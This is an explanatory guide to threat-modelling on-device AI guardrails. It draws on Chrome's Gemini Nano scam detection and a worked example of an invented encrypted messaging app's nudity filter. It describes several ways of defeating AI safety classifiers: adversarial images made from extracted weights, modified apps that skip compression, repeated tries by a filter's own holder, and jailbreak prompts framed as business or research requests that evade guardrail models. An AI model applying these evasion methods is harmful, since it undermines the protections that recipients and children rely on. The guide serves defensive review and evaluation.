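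The attacker can also start again with the new model. Once Miao and colleagues had developed their method, they took an average of 10.7 minutes to produce an altered screenshot on an ordinary computer. An update that changes only the weights may therefore only briefly delay an attacker who already has working tools. A change to the model's design or input format could take longer to analyse. A change on the server is even harder to study, because the attacker sees only the changed answers.

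Some devices may have no model at all. Gemini Nano can take up as much as 4 GB, and a Google spokesperson says in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* that it uninstalls itself when a computer is low on resources. Users can also disable it, which may limit Chrome's fraud warnings, as heise online's *Chrome* reported in May 2026. A provider that counts only the devices with the latest model would overlook the people using these devices.

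### The privacy cost of asking the server

With Standard Protection, Chrome first checks whether a site is on a list of safe sites stored on the device. If it isn't, Chrome sends Google a disguised part of the site's address through another company's server, which hides the user's IP address. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* explains that neither company can connect a real web address with the user's IP address.

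This protection is weaker for suspicious pages, because Chrome may send the full address and parts of the page directly to Google. Pourmohamad and colleagues point out that an address can contain sensitive information, so a false alarm can expose an innocent person's data. They also found that Chrome's password protection sent a list of other sites where the user had saved the same password.

Enhanced Protection sends Google more data, including information about browser extensions and the computer. If the user is signed in, Google links data across their account to protect them in its other services. This helps the server recognise a threat that starts in an email and continues on a website, but it also gives Google a more detailed record of what the user does.

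Chrome's scam detection runs Gemini Nano locally, but for users with Enhanced Protection, Chrome sends the model's conclusions about the page to Google. The Google spokesperson quoted by Thurrott said that Gemini Nano powers scam detection "without sending your data to the cloud", which is misleading as a description of the whole feature. heise online found that Chrome 148 had dropped a similar promise from the description of its on-device AI setting, though the reason was unclear.

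Sending doubtful cases to a server could be much more intrusive when the guardrail checks private photos. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of someone's 2,000 photos, the provider would receive 20 innocent pictures. A nudity filter's results are most likely to be uncertain for medical photos, beach photos and photos of children in the bath, so the 20 would tend to be pictures like these. When the filter correctly flagged a photo, it would send the provider the kind of image that the UK plan is supposed to stop children from sharing.

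The device could send a short description or a set of numbers instead of the photo. The server would receive less information about the user but would also have less evidence for correcting the device's mistake. If the attacker had fooled the model that wrote the description, the description might repeat the error.

### When the server can't help

A device-first filter can run only its on-device checks when it has no connection. Chrome, for example, can fall back on its stored list of unsafe sites when a request to the privacy server fails. The list still catches known sites but is less up to date than Google's copy. If a guardrail works this way, the phone's owner might disconnect it deliberately to avoid the server's check.

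The app could hold doubtful items until the connection returns. This is reasonable for a photo that someone wants to send, because sending requires a connection anyway. It works badly for a camera or a local chatbot, whose users expect an immediate result. For these, the provider has to judge the device's filter without counting on the server's checks.

End-to-end encryption also prevents the provider's server from checking the contents of messages, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. If the app sent the server a readable copy of every message for checking, the encryption would no longer keep the contents from the provider. Sending copies of only the doubtful messages would let the provider read fewer of them.

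A provider that wants to keep the promise has to check the contents on the device. Without reading the contents, its server can still look for suspicious behaviour, such as a new account contacting hundreds of strangers. It can also examine messages that recipients report, which may include some that the device's filter missed.

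## A worked threat model and how to review it

Wren is an invented messaging app with end-to-end encryption. Its servers can't read messages, so a filter on each phone checks incoming images and covers nude ones with a grey box, which the recipient can tap to remove. The numbers for Wren are also invented, and a real provider would replace them with its own measurements.

| Invented figure | Value |
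|---|---|
| Phones running the filter | 10 million |
| Images each phone receives per day | 20 |
| Unwanted nude images per day, all phones together | 20,000 |
| Unaltered nude images the filter misses | 5% |
| Innocent images the filter covers | 0.1% |

### Who the filter protects

The filter protects people who don't want to receive nude images. They hold the phones it runs on and want it to work. Someone who does want such an image can tap the box to see it, so they have little reason to attack the filter.

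The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning each policy into a requirement for the safeguards and naming the attackers and assumptions behind it. For Wren, the policy "Users may not send unwanted nude images" becomes a requirement that no more than 3,000 of the 20,000 unwanted images a day appear uncovered, even after someone has published a way to fool the filter. The guidance doesn't cover protection against model theft, so an on-device filter needs its own entries for that.

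### Attackers and their budgets

In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) discuss AI on devices such as drones and heart monitors. They argue that a security claim means little unless it states the attacker's budget of queries, time, equipment and captured devices.

| Attacker | Goal | Budget (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hobbyist | Publish a way to fool the filter | Four weeks, two phones, a desktop computer and unlimited private tries |
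| Sender of unwanted nude images | Get an image shown uncovered | Ten minutes and the hobbyist's published tool |
| Person causing false alarms | Get an innocent image covered | The same tool and an image that many people will forward |

Wren's threat model leaves out malware that controls the recipient's phone, because such malware could read the images without defeating the filter. Wren's makers record this decision so that a reviewer can challenge it.

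### What one phone exposes and what an attacker gains

The model file is encrypted in storage but readable in ordinary memory while the filter runs. A skilled owner can also recover the threshold and the code that resizes images. The makers assume that someone will publish a working copy within six months of release (invented).

To estimate the gain, testers with a copy of the model altered 1,000 nude images and sent them to another phone, where 800 appeared uncovered (invented). The makers guess that 10% of senders would use a published tool. The number of unwanted images that get through each day would then be

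$$20{,}000 \times (0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.80) = 2{,}500$$

Without the tool, it would be 1,000.

### Spread to other phones

Every phone has the same weights, so an altered image that works on one phone should work on nearly all of them. Wren could instead give its users different variants of the classifier. In the VeilNN experiments by Zhang and colleagues, about 46% of attacks carried over between variants. At that rate, the tool would account for about 740 images of the daily total, down from 1,600.

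Oesch and colleagues recommend reporting such results separately for each number of devices the attacker captures. Wren's makers decide against variants for the first release because they would have to test each one for false alarms.

### Tampering, protections and server checks

Senders can't tamper with the filter on the recipient's phone, but they can modify their own copy of Wren. The app normally compresses an image before sending it, which spoils some alterations, but a modified app can skip this step. So the testers used a modified app when they measured the 80% success rate.

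Wren encrypts the model file to slow copying and retrains the filter every 12 weeks. A trusted execution environment isn't practical for an ordinary app like Wren.

The server can't see images, but it can limit a new account to sending images to five strangers a day. It also receives reports from users. If 20% of the people who see an unwanted nude image report it (an invented figure), the provider normally gets 200 reports a day. A rise to 500 would suggest that a tool is circulating.

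### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but Wren checks a great many images:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.001 = 200{,}000$$

The filter therefore blocks about 200,000 innocent images every day. It also correctly covers 19,000 unwanted ones, so only about one covered image in twelve is an unwanted nude. (This leaves out nude images that the recipients wanted.)

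An individual user would get about seven false alarms a year and could correct each with one tap, which is probably acceptable. If Wren instead sent every covered image to its staff, reviewing the false alarms alone, at 30 seconds each, would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 people working full time. The staff would also see 200,000 private pictures a day that broke no rule.

Even confirming the 0.1% rate takes a fairly large test. If a filter raises no false alarms on $n$ innocent images, its true false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Wren would need about 3,000 images without a false alarm to support a claim of 0.1%, and 300,000 to support a claim of 0.001%. The images also have to resemble what people send, including beach photos and medical pictures.

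Deliberate false alarms could outnumber accidental ones. If someone alters a popular picture so that the filter covers it, and a million people receive the altered version in one day, the attack causes five times as many false alarms as the filter's ordinary mistakes do.

### Remaining risk and who accepts it

The expected 2,500 uncovered images a day meet the requirement of no more than 3,000. But this depends on the guess that 10% of senders would use the tool. If the share were $a$, the limit would be reached when

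$$20{,}000 \times (0.05 + 0.75a) = 3{,}000$$

which gives $a \approx 13\%$. A small error in the guess would therefore reverse the conclusion. Wren's head of safety accepts the risk for six months and agrees to reconsider it at once if reports exceed 500 a day.

The European standards body ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lets companies choose controls according to their own risk tolerance. But recipients bear most of the harm, and Wren's managers can't accept that risk for them without telling them. The standard also requires companies to inform users about threats that developers can't resolve. Wren should tell users that some people may be able to get nude images past the filter.

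### If the phone's holder is the attacker

ETSI requires companies to consider the security risks of every new setting. Suppose Wren adds a setting for 2 million phones used by children (an invented figure). On these phones, only someone who passes an adult age check can remove the grey box, as in the UK government's plan for nudity filters. A teenager who wants to see an image from a partner now has a reason to attack the filter.

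| Entry | Recipient can remove the box | Teenager can't remove the box |
|---|---|---|
| Main attacker | A sender somewhere else | The phone's holder, often with the sender's help |
| Easiest attack | An image altered with a published tool | A modified copy of Wren, or another app |
| Result of one success | One uncovered image | With a modified app, every later image |
| Value of hiding the weights | Delays the tool | Very little |
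| Reports from recipients | Useful | Rare, because both people want the exchange |
| Cost of a false alarm | One tap | The child can't see the picture |

Even a teenager who can't modify the app can keep trying. If the filter misses each new picture with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The chance is lower if the pictures are similar.

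Wren's best remaining option is to use its control over message delivery. Without reading any images, the server could refuse to deliver messages to a copy of the app that fails attestation. This would make modified copies less useful, but it wouldn't stop a teenager from switching to another app.

The filter could still prevent some impulsive exchanges and give a child under pressure a reason to stop. But Wren could no longer promise a limit of 3,000 uncovered images a day, let alone that such exchanges are impossible. It would also block 40,000 innocent images a day that children couldn't open. The makers would need evidence that the benefit to children justifies this, because the case for adults depends on the one-tap correction.

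### Tests by people who hold the model

A reviewer should first find out what the testers had access to. To imitate the hobbyist, they need the weights, the threshold, the code that prepares images and a phone on which they can modify the app. ETSI requires security testing before release but only recommends that the testers be independent. A reviewer can reasonably insist on independence, since the team that built the filter may miss the same weaknesses in testing that it missed while building it.

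The testers should also adapt to the defences. If Wren retrains its filter on altered images, they should make new ones that target the retrained version. Oesch and colleagues warn that a defence isn't proven just because a simple attack fails.

Results should be reported separately for each attacker. In the published-tool scenario, 12.5% of all unwanted images get through, so Wren could truthfully advertise that it stops 87.5% of them. That average hides the difference between ordinary senders, who succeed 5% of the time, and those with the tool, who succeed 80% of the time. If more senders use the tool, the average will get worse even if the filter doesn't change.

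It also helps to know how success depends on effort. If testers reach 80% in one afternoon, Wren should expect a public tool much sooner than if they need the full four weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects this kind of evidence to a release decision.

### Guardrail models on prompts they haven't seen

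Developers often test filters on public collections of prompts, which may have been in the filters' training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research.

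Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the drop.

The two sets also differed in their share of harmless prompts, which was about 38% in the public set and 7% in the new one, so a model that allows almost everything would score much worse on the new set. Going by Young's figures, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so it did get worse at detecting harm. Llama Guard 3-8B's overall score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, so nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the change in the mixture of prompts.

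For the same reason, a small drop doesn't prove that a filter is good. The smallest drop was for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from 56.2% to 49.7%. A filter that blocked everything would have improved, from 62% on the public prompts to 93% on the new ones. So although Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, a reviewer should ask for misses and false alarms to be reported separately on unseen data.

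Some of the new prompts' labels are also debatable. In one prompt, a customer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has died, and the study counts it as a prompt to refuse. It isn't obvious why a guardrail trained to detect violence or hate should block it.

Young acknowledges that the study can't prove the models had trained on the public prompts. The models might just perform badly on an unfamiliar style. The study also didn't test images, long conversations or attackers who use a model's weights. The study gives Wren a good reason to test on unpublished images, but Wren can't use it to predict how many of them the filter will miss.

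Other studies found drops of very different sizes:

- *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how often a classifier gives a malicious prompt a higher score than a harmless one. The result was 99.7% on new prompts from familiar datasets and 91.2% when the researchers kept whole datasets out of training.
- *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen examples its F1 was zero, which means it caught no attacks at all.
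- *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes removing a contaminated category from a test. The share of attacks the model caught fell only from 80.6% to 78.4%.

A reviewer therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount, and has to ask for a new test.

Young also found that two guardrails sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. A reviewer of a language-model filter should check what the app does when the output isn't a valid verdict.

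### A plan for the day someone publishes the model

ETSI requires companies to write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. It also recommends being able to restore a "known good state". That helps after a faulty update but not after someone has published the weights, because the restored model is the one attackers are studying. Oesch and colleagues point out that a provider can cut off a device's future updates and keys but can't recall weights that someone has already extracted.

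Wren's plan therefore includes a reserve model, which the makers train and test in advance but don't ship:

1. On the first day, staff compare the published file with Wren's own releases to find out which version has leaked. They also tighten the limit on images from new accounts.
2. Within three days, testers use the published copy to make altered images and measure how many also fool the reserve model.
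3. If the result is good enough, Wren ships the reserve model and tells users what has happened.
4. The makers start training another reserve.

If 35% (an invented figure) of the altered images also fool the reserve model, the tool's daily total falls from 1,600 to 560 once every phone has updated. The reserve also needs its own false-alarm test, because a rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1% would mean covering another 200,000 innocent images a day.

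A reviewer should ask when the company last rehearsed the plan, and who can approve the replacement at a weekend.

### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Relying on secret weights | Nobody with a copy of the model has tested the filter, and there is no plan for its publication |
| Counting two copies of one model as two checks | The document multiplies their miss rates, for example 5% × 5% = 0.25%, without testing whether they miss the same images |
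| Assuming that the holder wants the filter | Every listed attacker is an outsider, although the holder can't switch the filter off |
| Combining different attackers | There is one overall robustness score |
| Ignoring the number of checks | The false-alarm rate appears as a percentage, with no daily total |
| Testing on familiar data | Anyone could have downloaded the test set before the developer trained the model |
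| Trusting the app to check itself | The app calculates its own hash, and no independent hardware confirms it |
| Treating attestation as proof of a correct verdict | The document doesn't consider false input to a genuine app |
| Treating an update as a recall | The recovery plan ends when the new model ships, with no estimate of how many old altered images still work |
| Leaving a risk without an owner | The document describes the risk as "accepted" but gives no name or review date |
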